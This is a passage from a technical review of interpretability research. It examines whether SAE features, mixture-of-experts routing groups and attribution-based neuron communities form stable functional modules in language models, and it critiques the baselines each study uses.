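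In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. They reproduced the effect in artificial data, where 80 features had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 recurred almost perfectly across seeds, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. However, the GPT-2 subspace combines all the unstable features and has an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the space available, so its recurrence is little evidence about small groups of features with particular functions.

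*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes another way this could happen. Models often represent a continuous quantity, such as temperature or the year, along a curve. An SAE covers the curve with many features, each active on one stretch, and a second SAE can divide the curve at different points. The two SAEs then have different individual features, although each set covers the same quantity.

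If this explanation is right, clustering by co-activation is difficult, because features for different stretches of a curve rarely fire on the same token. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar pattern in "feature families", where specific features fire together with a general one but rarely with each other. Bhalla and colleagues therefore estimate the direct link between each pair of features after allowing for all the others, and count a strong negative link as evidence of a relationship, as well as a strong positive one. On nine features for colours, days and temperature, this measure and the conditional probability of co-activation separated the three concepts best, while similarity of direction and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test is small, but it suggests that the agreement between geometry and co-occurrence in Li's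 broad groups may not extend to finer ones.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether co-activation groups recur across SAE seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, raises the possibility that broader semantic clusters are more consistent than single features, but does not present this as a measured result. A direct test would train several SAEs with different seeds, cluster each one's features on the same text, and compare the groups. Features have no shared names across SAEs, so the comparison would have to use what the groups do, such as when they are active.

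*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) provides a suitable measure. It gives each feature a weight equal to its share of total squared activation, then distributes the weights of one SAE's features among the other's, favouring pairs that are active on the same inputs. Any two groups of features can then be compared by how much of the first group's weight goes to the second. Suppose three features in the second SAE split the activation of one feature in the first equally, each being active on different inputs. Each has an activation similarity of only 0.58 to the original, but together they can receive all of its weight. The paper applies the measure to groups of features chosen by how active they are, but not to co-activation clusters.

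The test would also need text from a single source, or a correction for differences between sources. Otherwise, two SAEs with quite different features would probably both produce a code and mathematics group on the Pile, because code differs so much from the rest of the collection.

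## Groups of experts in mixture-of-experts models

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are parts of the model itself, so they avoid the instability of SAE features. Each expert is a separate block within the feed-forward part of a layer, and a small component called the router sends each token to only a few experts.

### How routing works

For each token, the router works in four steps:

1. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a weight matrix, which gives one score, h, per expert.
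2. It converts the scores into routing weights that are positive and sum to 1, using g(i) = exp(h(i)) / Σ exp(h(j)).
3. It selects the k experts with the highest weights.
4. It adds the outputs of those k experts, each multiplied by its routing weight.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and OLMoE, an open research model, selects 8 of 64.

Mixture-of-experts models allow an unusually direct test of whether functional groups recur. The architecture fixes the units, and software can record which experts the router selects for every token, so researchers only have to infer how the experts group together. But engineers choose the number and size of the experts before training, so experts need not correspond one-to-one with functions. The router also selects experts before they process the token, so a routing record shows which experts were used but not what they computed.

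### A "standing committee" of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested whether the same experts are used most in every subject. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, humanities, and business and law.

Their basic measure is the Expert Contribution Index (ECI), the expected routing weight of an expert in a domain:

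ECI(i,d) = average of g(i) over the prompts in domain d

The ECI depends on how much weight the router gives an expert, as well as how often. An expert with a weight of 0.1 on every prompt has an ECI of 0.1, while one with a weight of 0.4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has an ECI of 0.2. Wang and colleagues used the weights at the last token of each prompt.

They then identified a "standing committee" in each layer:

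1. Rank the experts by ECI within each domain, and give rank k + 1 to every expert outside the top k.
2. Keep the experts that reach the top k in more than 80% of domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
3. Compute the mean and variance of each remaining expert's rank across domains.
4. Keep only the experts that no other candidate beats on both measures.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Layers where the share exceeds half |
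|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

Wang and colleagues write that the committee consistently receives the majority of the routing weight, but their layer-by-layer results support this in only 15 of 90 layers. The committee's share is still far above an equal share, which would be 1.6% for a single expert out of 64.

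The top-k lists also overlapped strongly between domains. Their average intersection over union was about 0.87 in all three models, so two domains in OLMoE typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. The lowest overlap was 0.80 in OLMoE, 0.71 in DeepSeek and 0.53 in Qwen3.

### What popularity and the choice of token can explain

The committee persists across the nine domains partly by definition, because step 2 removes any expert that doesn't persist. It is small partly because of step 4. In OLMoE's first layer, for example, expert 49 ranks first in every domain, so no other expert can match it on either measure and it forms the committee alone, no matter how many others recur.

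Wang and colleagues did not compare this persistence with a null model that keeps each expert's overall popularity, such as one that shuffles the domain labels among the prompts. After shuffling, every domain would be a random sample of the same prompts, so the nine top-k lists would be nearly identical. Popularity alone is therefore enough to produce a committee. The procedure also does not measure co-activation, so it shows that the members are individually popular but not that they work as a group.

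Using the last token may also make the domains look alike. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:". According to earlier work cited by Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, the token itself often determines the routing regardless of context. They average routing weights over the whole text because the weights vary so much from token to token.

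Wang and colleagues report Gini coefficients that fit this explanation. The coefficient runs from 0, when all experts have equal weight, to nearly 1, when one expert has all of it. If the same eight experts always shared the weight equally, it would be 0.875 for OLMoE, which has 64 experts, and 0.94 for Qwen3, which has 128. The reported averages are only slightly higher, at 0.90 and 0.95. Selecting eight experts from a larger pool raises the coefficient by arithmetic alone, whereas Wang and colleagues suggest that larger pools strengthen the dominance of a few experts.

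A common ending cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found small committees when they repeated the DeepSeek analysis on web text in ten languages, which has no fixed final words. These committees received 12% to 66% of the routing weight. In the 14 layers reported for both datasets, only 8 of the 28 committee members on web text were also members on MMLU, each in a different layer. This overlap is still greater than chance, since random committees of the same sizes would have about one expert in common over all 14 layers.

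Membership also depends on the routing settings. When Wang and colleagues changed the number of experts selected per token in OLMoE from eight to six, 39% of the original committee remained. With four experts per token, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, less than 30% did. The finding that a small leading group exists is therefore more robust than the list of its members.

### Disabling the committee

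Wang and colleagues also tested whether the committee affects performance by suppressing its routing weights in one DeepSeek layer at a time and rescaling the remaining weights. Correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of prompts with no answer rose from 3% to at least 33%.

Some of these experts are clearly important. The committee in layer 10 is a single expert, and suppressing it reduced correct answers to 9%. Masking the committee in the last layer left only about 5% of the answers the model gave correct, compared with 25% for guessing, so masking probably disrupted answering in general, as it did when Liu and colleagues masked networks in Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the committee with random experts or with equally popular experts outside it, so the damage may come from removing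 a large share of the routing weight, whichever experts held it.

They also argue that committee members handle reasoning and grammar, while other experts supply specialised knowledge. Their evidence is a chart of tokens such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" that repeatedly activate the same members. The chart includes only tokens that do this in at least three domains. Chemical symbols and financial terms rarely appear in three domains, so the rule itself favours common words.

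### Specialised in detail but general by domain

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that each expert specialises in a collection of unrelated narrow topics, which they call superposed specialisation. For example, one expert was active on C/C++ preprocessor directives and also on herbs and spices.

An expert that specializes in certain topics can look general when its use is measured by domain. Suppose a layer has ten experts, and text falls into five domains of 20 equally common topics each. If the router sends each topic to a single expert, and each expert receives two topics from every domain, then each expert processes exactly 10% of the tokens in each domain. Knowing that a text is about medicine doesn't help predict which expert will process it, even though its topic determines the expert.

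Lasy and colleagues used SAE features in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b to test whether each expert has a single coherent domain. They estimated how much each feature raised an expert's score relative to the score that expert needed to be selected, and assigned each feature to at most one expert. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted it and had a language model describe them. They then used k-means to sort the descriptions into about 50 semantic clusters. They reasoned that if an expert had a single coherent domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster.

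The features fell into 10.8 clusters on average in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss. Twenty features placed at random among 50 equal clusters would occupy about 16.6. The experts are therefore far from having a single narrow theme, but their features are more related than chance would predict. However, one cluster is a very strict standard for a domain, because with 50 clusters a medical expert could occupy several, such as anatomy, diseases and procedures. Real clusters also differ in size, which lowers the number that random features would occupy, so the experts may be less coherent than the comparison with 16.6 suggests. Exchanging features between experts at random would give a better baseline.

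A second test used about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile. For each expert and source, Lasy and colleagues divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A value of 1 means that the source makes up the same share of the expert's tokens as of the whole corpus. In early, middle and late layers of gpt-oss, most values were near 1, but some experts had much higher values for GitHub code or scientific papers. Each expert's values must average 1 when weighted by source size, so if most are slightly below 1, a few must be well above it. The results rule out a layer in which every source has its own experts, but they are consistent with a few experts being strongly specialized in particular sources.

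### Experts that favour a language or domain

Bandarkar and colleagues compared how mixture-of-experts models route the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. In four models, routing for the other languages generally differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones, though OLMoE, which was trained in English, fitted this pattern only for languages it handled fairly well.

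To find specialised experts, Bandarkar and colleagues measured how much more often the router selects each expert on a particular language or subject than on general text. Most experts had differences near zero, but a few had large positive ones. No expert with a difference of at least 30 percentage points was specialised both for languages other than English and for mathematics or medicine. Bandarkar and colleagues see this as strong evidence of modularity, but the lists of specialised experts are so short that they may not overlap simply by chance. Two random lists of 30 from Qwen3's 6,144 experts would share only about 0.15 experts on average.

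Their steering experiments are better evidence. They identified experts that the router favoured on English mathematics problems, and raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model solved problems in ten other languages. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points in the three models tested. In Qwen3, they raised the scores of only 22 of the 3,584 experts in the target layers. Steering in other layers, or towards the multilingual experts, reduced performance. The mathematics experts therefore contribute to mathematics across languages, although the main results do not show whether boosting them would help or harm performance in medicine.

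Whether an expert counts as specialised depends on the definition. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) first lists the experts that the router selects most often for each language, then calls an expert exclusive only if one language dominates its use. An expert that is selected often for every language can therefore appear on every list without being exclusive to any language. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, also adjust for how often an expert is selected overall, by comparing the mix of tokens it processes with the average mix for its layer.

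For most experts, Herbst and colleagues obtained natural-language descriptions that predicted when the expert would be active, with F1 scores above 0.8 (F1 combines the accuracy and completeness of the predictions). Lasy and colleagues point out that the expert was active in half the test examples, so always predicting "active" would score 0.67. In their own test, the expert was active in 15% of examples, so always predicting "active" scores 0.26. Descriptions made by Herbst's method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss and 0.31 for OLMoE on this test, while descriptions based on SAE features scored 0.49 and 0.60.

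Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) help reconcile the two sides in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* by looking at neurons inside experts. In six models, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the routing weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. The same-domain samples came from the same datasets, so some of the agreement may reflect a dataset's style.

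Zhou and colleagues controlled for the popularity of experts. If both samples drew many neurons from the same popular experts, they would overlap even if the neurons within each expert were chosen at random. They calculated this expected overlap, keeping the number of neurons from each expert fixed, and found that the real overlap was 22 to 40 points higher on average. The difference between domains also remained after they divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert processed.

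The neurons selected for only one domain were concentrated in 13–23% of the experts, which also held neurons for other domains. The router sent these experts 4 to 26 percentage points more of its traffic on their own domain than on others, so an expert can serve several domains and still favour one. Neuron sets also varied with format, overlapping by only 35% between free-form and multiple-choice versions of similar material, compared with over 60% between samples in the same format. All nine of Wang's domains use multiple-choice questions, which may explain some of their shared routing.

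### Load balancing and shared experts

Routers tend to overuse a few experts and leave the rest poorly trained, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training. Lasy and colleagues argue that this penalty discourages broad specialisation. If a training batch is mostly code, spreading its tokens evenly means sending code to every expert. The argument is strongest for small batches. It applies less to OLMoE, whose batches contained 4 million tokens, enough to mix many subjects.

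The load-balancing penalty also makes specialisation depend on the training mix. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that when most training text is English, it spreads English over many experts and leaves rarer languages with only a few. A language can then appear to have dedicated experts partly because it was rare in training.

A model can use its experts evenly over all training tokens and still have a standing committee at one position. For example, an expert could handle nearly every final token in a quiz prompt and still process no more than its share of tokens overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that balancing may work against the model's natural organisation, but they did not compare models trained with and without the penalty.

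Some designs include shared experts, which process every token and are meant to handle common patterns so that the routed experts can specialise. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two in each layer. Wang and colleagues excluded them from the committees and still found leading groups among the routed experts, so shared experts do not prevent concentration. Comparing the three models can't show whether shared experts reduce it, because the models also differ in size, training and the number of experts selected.

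### What carries over to models without experts

Dense models run every neuron on every token, with no router, no competition for a limited number of places and no balancing penalty. A standing committee of experts in a mixture-of-experts model is therefore not evidence that a similar group exists in a dense model. Dense models may still have groups of neurons for particular domains even though experts match domains only weakly, since Zhou and colleagues found domain-specific sets of neurons inside mixed experts.

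The language results apply better to dense models. Bandarkar and colleagues note that earlier studies of dense models found representations common to many languages in the middle layers, so this division does not seem to depend on experts.

The same measurement problems apply to clusters of neurons in dense models. A cluster whose average activity is the same on medicine, law and code may still respond to narrow topics within each. Some neurons are also influential on most prompts, and they could make the lists of influential neurons for different tasks overlap, as frequently selected experts do.

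## Grouping neurons by their influence on the prediction

A neuron can be highly active and still have almost no effect on the model's prediction of the next token. Later layers may make little use of its output, or another neuron may cancel it. Its output may also raise the scores of all candidate tokens equally, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. To find groups that affect predictions, some researchers cluster neurons by attribution instead of activation. Attribution is an estimate of how much each neuron influences a particular output.

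Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how few neurons this approach needs. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, favored singular or plural verbs after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". About 200 hidden neurons, chosen by attribution, reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly when the researchers held the others at their average activations. The researchers needed about 100 times as many units when they used MLP outputs, which Liu and colleagues call neurons. In a separate example about state capitals, Arora, Wu and colleagues sorted 23 influential neurons by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and called for a principled way to cluster neurons.

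In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) automated the search and applied it to the same model, which has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden neurons each.

### From influence scores to groups

Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. They added about half a million prompts aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. These included code, quiz answers and grammar in four languages other than English.

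For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token:

a = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation, and ŷ is the model's most probable next token, whether or not it is correct. The gradient, ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h, is the rate at which that token's log probability changes with h. The product of h and the gradient estimates how much the log probability would change if the activation fell to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant as it fell.

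Suppose one neuron has an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of −1.6. Their scores are 0.08 and 0.8, so the second neuron is ten times as influential, although its activation is one sixteenth as large. Its negative gradient means that it made the predicted token less likely. The score ignores the sign, so a group can contain both neurons that make the predicted token more likely and neurons that make it less likely.

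Shilov and colleagues checked the score against neurons that other researchers had found by a different method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model uses for addition, both in plain sums and in questions about hours, weekdays and months. Asked which month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from a month question into an unrelated sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

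The 40 neurons with the highest average attribution in that layer included many of those already known:

| Type of question | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would include one of the known neurons less than one time in ten, so this is a good result for a score that takes so little compute. But it tests only whether the score can rank known neurons highly when all the prompts come from one task, which is easier than finding the group in a large mixture of text.

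For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. This gives 150 neurons, or about 0.03% of those available. They left out the last two layers because influence there was spread over more neurons. Each included layer supplies five neurons even if it contributes little to the prediction.

They then counted, for every pair of neurons, the prompts on which both ranked in the top five in their layers. Neurons that often rank this high will often do so together by chance, so they converted each count to a z-score that measures how far it exceeds the number expected from the two neurons' separate frequencies. They linked two neurons if they did so together on at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8.

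One common version of this calculation divides the excess by the square root of the expected count. If two neurons each make the top five on 1% of ten million prompts, they should appear together about 1,000 times by chance. The square root of 1,000 is about 32, so a z-score of 8 requires about 1,250 joint appearances.

The z-score corrects for how often each neuron makes the top five, but not for two neurons being influential on the same kind of text. Clustering activations over mixed prompts has the same problem. Suppose both neurons are influential only on mathematical pages, which make up a quarter of the prompts, and vary independently within them. Each then makes the top five on 4% of the mathematical pages, and both do on about 4,000 pages. Their z-score is about 95, well above the threshold. Computing the expected counts separately for each source would remove the part of the link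 that comes from the kind of text.

Finally, Shilov and colleagues divided the graph into groups, which they call communities, with an algorithm named Leiden. It tries to maximise this score:

Q = Σ [ W(i) − γ × n(i)(n(i) − 1)/2 ]

W(i) is the total weight of the links inside group i, n(i) is the number of neurons in the group, and γ is the resolution. A group adds to the score only if its average link, counting missing links as zero, is stronger than γ. Whether two groups should merge depends only on the links between them, so the score avoids the tendency of modularity maximisation to merge small groups in large graphs.

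A higher resolution gives smaller groups. Suppose neuron B has links of strength 300 to both A and C, which are not linked to each other. At γ = 128, grouping all three scores 600 − 384 = 216 and grouping only A and B scores 172, so the algorithm keeps all three together. At γ = 256, grouping all three scores −168, while pairing B with either A or C scores 44. Because the two pairings score the same, a slight change in the prompts can change which neuron is left out.

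Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and discarded groups with more than 128 neurons. Two groups can share neurons only if they come from different resolutions.

They also separated out 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked in the top five in their layers on more than 20% of all prompts. Like the frequently selected experts that Wang and colleagues found, these neurons each appear often but do not necessarily work together.

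### Testing whether a group is necessary and sufficient

Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on about nine million new prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) × log[ p(t) / q(t) ]

Here p(t) is the original probability of token t, q(t) is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means it has fallen to about 50%.

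A group may have neurons in many layers, and each test covers some or all of those layers. A group passes on a prompt if it meets all three conditions in the same set of layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | The group's members | At least 0.7 |
| The layers are necessary | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
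| The group is sufficient | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Arora and colleagues call similar properties completeness and faithfulness. The condition on the layers matters because if the model gave the same prediction without any of the neurons in a layer, keeping almost any group in that layer would seem sufficient.

Keeping the always-on neurons also makes the damage easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues' masking sometimes made the model stop giving usable answers, and removing the few neurons that influence most predictions could do the same here. But when the always-on neurons are kept, they may contribute to effects that are attributed to a group alone.

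Setting a neuron to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, particularly if the neuron is usually far from zero. A common alternative is to replace the activation with its average. Shilov and colleagues used only zeros in their main tests. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on verb agreement, both methods led to the same overall conclusions. This makes it less likely that the choice of method changes the conclusions, although it could for other behaviours.

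The procedure tests each group several times on each prompt and counts one success as a pass. The researchers list the group's layers in order and test every unbroken run of entries in that list, which makes 21 tests per prompt for a group with neurons in six layers. A fair comparison with random groups requires the same number of tests for those groups.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

The clearest example is a group that favours words starting with a vowel after "an". It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with the article "an". The group is therefore highly specific to "an", but this figure doesn't show how often it matters after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured that on a separate sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the group passed the tests on them.

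They focused on six of the group's neurons, which are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Together, those layers contain 86,016 hidden neurons, four of which are always on.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
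| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's average probability was 0.57 before any intervention, so removing the six neurons changes most predictions drastically. For example, after "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top token changes from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons has almost no effect, but that is a weak baseline because most neurons have little influence on any one prediction.

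Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all 86,016. This may be because the remaining neurons usually promote whichever word suits the meaning, and without the six, nothing in these layers rules out words that start with a consonant. But removing the six has little effect on common expressions such as "to give you an example", presumably because the rest of the phrase already determines the next word.

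To see how the six neurons contribute to the prediction, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which all six together had passed and tested all 64 combinations of them. In every test, they kept the four always-on neurons and set everything else in the six layers to zero.

| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
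| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 alone produces most of the group's effect on the prediction, but removing it barely changes the prediction when the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace each other. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six mattered.

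Other groups are less redundant. One group of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing just one of these neurons, in layer 23, raises the group's average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So some groups that pass the tests consist of neurons that can nearly replace one another, while others depend on one neuron that the rest support.

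### How much the groups explain

With all six resolutions pooled, at least one group passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", but this can mean only that a group accounts for what the hidden neurons of one layer contribute to one predicted token. The other 31 layers and all the attention heads still work as usual, and the interventions don't change the earlier tokens, so the group does not produce the prediction on its own.

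Stricter requirements reduce the figure:

| Requirement | Share of prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer, any of the six resolutions | 10.3% |
| At least one layer, best single resolution (γ = 256) | 5.7% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least 12 layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, groups of at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least eight layers, groups of at most 16 neurons | 2.5% |

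Groups that explain a prompt usually account for several layers, since coverage falls only from 10.3% to 8.7% when a group must account for four layers instead of one. A few groups also provide a large share of the total coverage, with ten of them covering about 1.5% of all prompts at γ = 256.

Not all of the other 90% of prompts are evidence against small functional groups. If a prediction survives the loss of each set of layers the researchers tried, no group can pass the test on that prompt, because the layers themselves fail it. Shilov and colleagues add that the search may miss a group because the data contain too few relevant prompts, the score ranks its neurons too low, or the algorithm separates them.

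### Influence compared with activity

Shilov and colleagues also tested whether clustering by activity would have found the same kind of group. They repeated the search on one million prompts with eight scores and evaluated each result on the same 852,263 prompts. The figures below give the share of those prompts explained by up to 10,000 groups, added in order of how many new prompts each one explained.

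| How neurons are scored | Share of prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| *Shuffled groups* | 2.91% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
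| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

The researchers made the shuffled groups from the groups that were found with the first score and had explained at least one prompt. They swapped neurons between these groups at random within each layer, so every group kept its size and its layers, and every neuron appeared as often as before. This is a stricter baseline than random neurons because every neuron in the shuffled groups is influential on some prompt. The original groups beat the shuffled ones by about seven percentage points, which measures the benefit of grouping the right neurons together.

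Even so, the shuffled groups reach about 29% of the original coverage, probably because some neurons can pass the tests almost alone in one layer, whichever neurons they are grouped with. Coverage of 10% should therefore be compared with 3% rather than zero. The gap is much wider for the most useful groups, as the first ten shuffled groups explain less than 0.2% of prompts.

All three scores based on activity alone fall slightly below the shuffled baseline. Grouping the most active neurons by how often they appear together therefore does no better on these tests than grouping influential neurons at random. Weighting activity by the size of a neuron's output weights hardly helps, so the problem is not just that some active neurons have small outputs. The important factor is whether the output changes the choice between tokens in that context, which the gradient takes into account.

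The comparison somewhat favours grouping by influence, because the tests measure changes in the next-token prediction and the successful scores estimate nearly the same changes. However, a group had to reproduce the effect of whole layers on new prompts, and a high score for each member does not guarantee this.

The result applies only partly to Yu and colleagues' modules. They clustered every neuron by its average activity over the whole prompt, and with 20 modules in the 7B model, each would contain roughly 26,000 neurons. Shilov and colleagues measured activity only at the last token and discarded any group with more than 128 neurons. Their comparison shows that activity is a poor way to find small groups that control the next token, but it does not directly test large modules associated with a topic or a type of text.

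A test on one token could easily miss the contribution of a topic module. Suppose a set of neurons makes football vocabulary slightly more likely throughout a match report, and so raises the log probability of each correct token by 0.02. Removing the set would change any one prediction by far less than the threshold. Over 500 tokens, however, the increases add up to 10, which makes the whole report about 22,000 times as likely. A topic module may also work by changing how the model represents earlier words, which attention heads then use. Shilov and colleagues intervene only at the last position, so they would not detect that effect either.

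To test a topic module fairly, researchers would need to remove it at every position and measure the loss over whole passages, both on the module's own topic and on others. They would then need to compare this with the loss after removing matched random groups of neurons.

### What the groups do

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify the 5,281 groups at γ = 256 that explained at least ten new prompts. For each group, they gave the classifier up to 100 of those prompts, with the studied model's predictions before and after the group was removed.

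| Function | Share of groups | Share of prompts covered by classified groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing or favouring a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing part of a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most groups deal with small details of text. One completes "each other", but only where the phrase fits. Another, with two neurons in layer 29, suppresses the word "fraction" and related words. Removing it raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74. Other groups close brackets, complete HTML tags or choose between "is" and "are" after "there".

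Few of the groups correspond to skills such as translation, history or programming. The closest to a skill is a group of 42 neurons for multiplication, which the model uses for explicit products, prime factors and unit conversions. Without this group, the model completes "799 = 17 ×" with 43 instead of 47. Another group has eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19, but Shilov and colleagues do not report how many of these are among the 28 that Feucht and colleagues found.

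These groups make the idea of a task-specific module harder to apply. The group for "an" has one narrow function, but that function is needed in English text about cookery, law and physics alike. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied perform one operation, which the model uses for both sums and calendar questions. Such groups serve many tasks if "task" means a subject or a type of question, and are specialised only if it means a single step in predicting a word.

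The shares in the table depend partly on the method. Groups that control the next word are the most likely to pass a test on the next word, and common phrases provide many chances to find such groups. Shilov and colleagues also warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. The classifier was given only prompts on which a group had passed, so its labels don't show whether the group was inactive on other prompts that called for the same function. Few groups other than the one for "an" have been checked for this.

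### Whether the same groups would return

The groups also work on new text. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 resolutions and looked for the six that together explained the most prompts. They found the same six on new prompts as on the prompts they had used to build the groups. Coverage was also nearly identical, at 10.21% on the original prompts and 10.28% on the new ones. If the groups had reflected accidents of the original sample, coverage should have dropped on the new prompts.

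This is evidence that a fixed list of groups remains useful, but it doesn't show that a second search would produce the same list. Shilov and colleagues say that the groups are sensitive to both the data used to build the graph and the resolution. In their results, the best single resolution explains 5.7% of prompts, but all six together explain almost twice as many, so different resolutions must often yield different useful groups.

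They do not compare the groups' neurons across independent runs or different collections of text. The searches on one million and ten million prompts reached similar coverage, but could have done so with different neurons. The same applies to the three gradient targets, which each explained about 9% or 10% of prompts.

Other work suggests that agreement might be limited. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used attribution to select the most influential 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. With one attribution method, a median of only 3.9% of an example's selected neurons were also selected in at least half of the other examples. With another method, the median was 4.5%. The two methods also produced very different sets of recurring neurons for the same task, with an average intersection over union of 0.16.

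These figures do not directly indicate how much agreement to expect for Shilov's groups. Ten per cent of the neurons in these models is more than 20,000, so most of the selected neurons are far less clearly important than the top five in a layer. Shilov and colleagues also keep only neurons that are repeatedly influential together, which removes most of those that appear only once. The low overlap between attribution methods is a more relevant concern, because a different score could change which neurons enter the graph.

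A direct test would build the graph separately from two halves of the prompts and compare each group with its closest counterpart, using groups shuffled within layers as the baseline. Redundancy would complicate the results. If one search returned the "an" neurons in layers 5 and 14, and another returned those in layers 5 and 12, both pairs would largely preserve the prediction, but they would share only one of three neurons. Researchers would therefore need to report both how many members each group shares with its counterpart and whether the two groups have the same effect on the same new prompts.

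## Grouping prompts by the computation they use

Researchers can also cluster prompts instead of components. They pool prompts from several tasks, group them by what happens inside the model without using the task labels, and check whether the groups match the tasks. If one task's prompts fall into several groups, the model may handle them in different ways. If two tasks share a group, the model may use the same computation for both. Yu and colleagues group prompts and neurons together, but the studies below group only the prompts and look for components afterwards, if at all.

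### Similar gradients as a sign of shared computation

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that language models learn indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that larger models perform better because they have learned more of them. To find these quanta, the researchers clustered individual predictions by their gradients.

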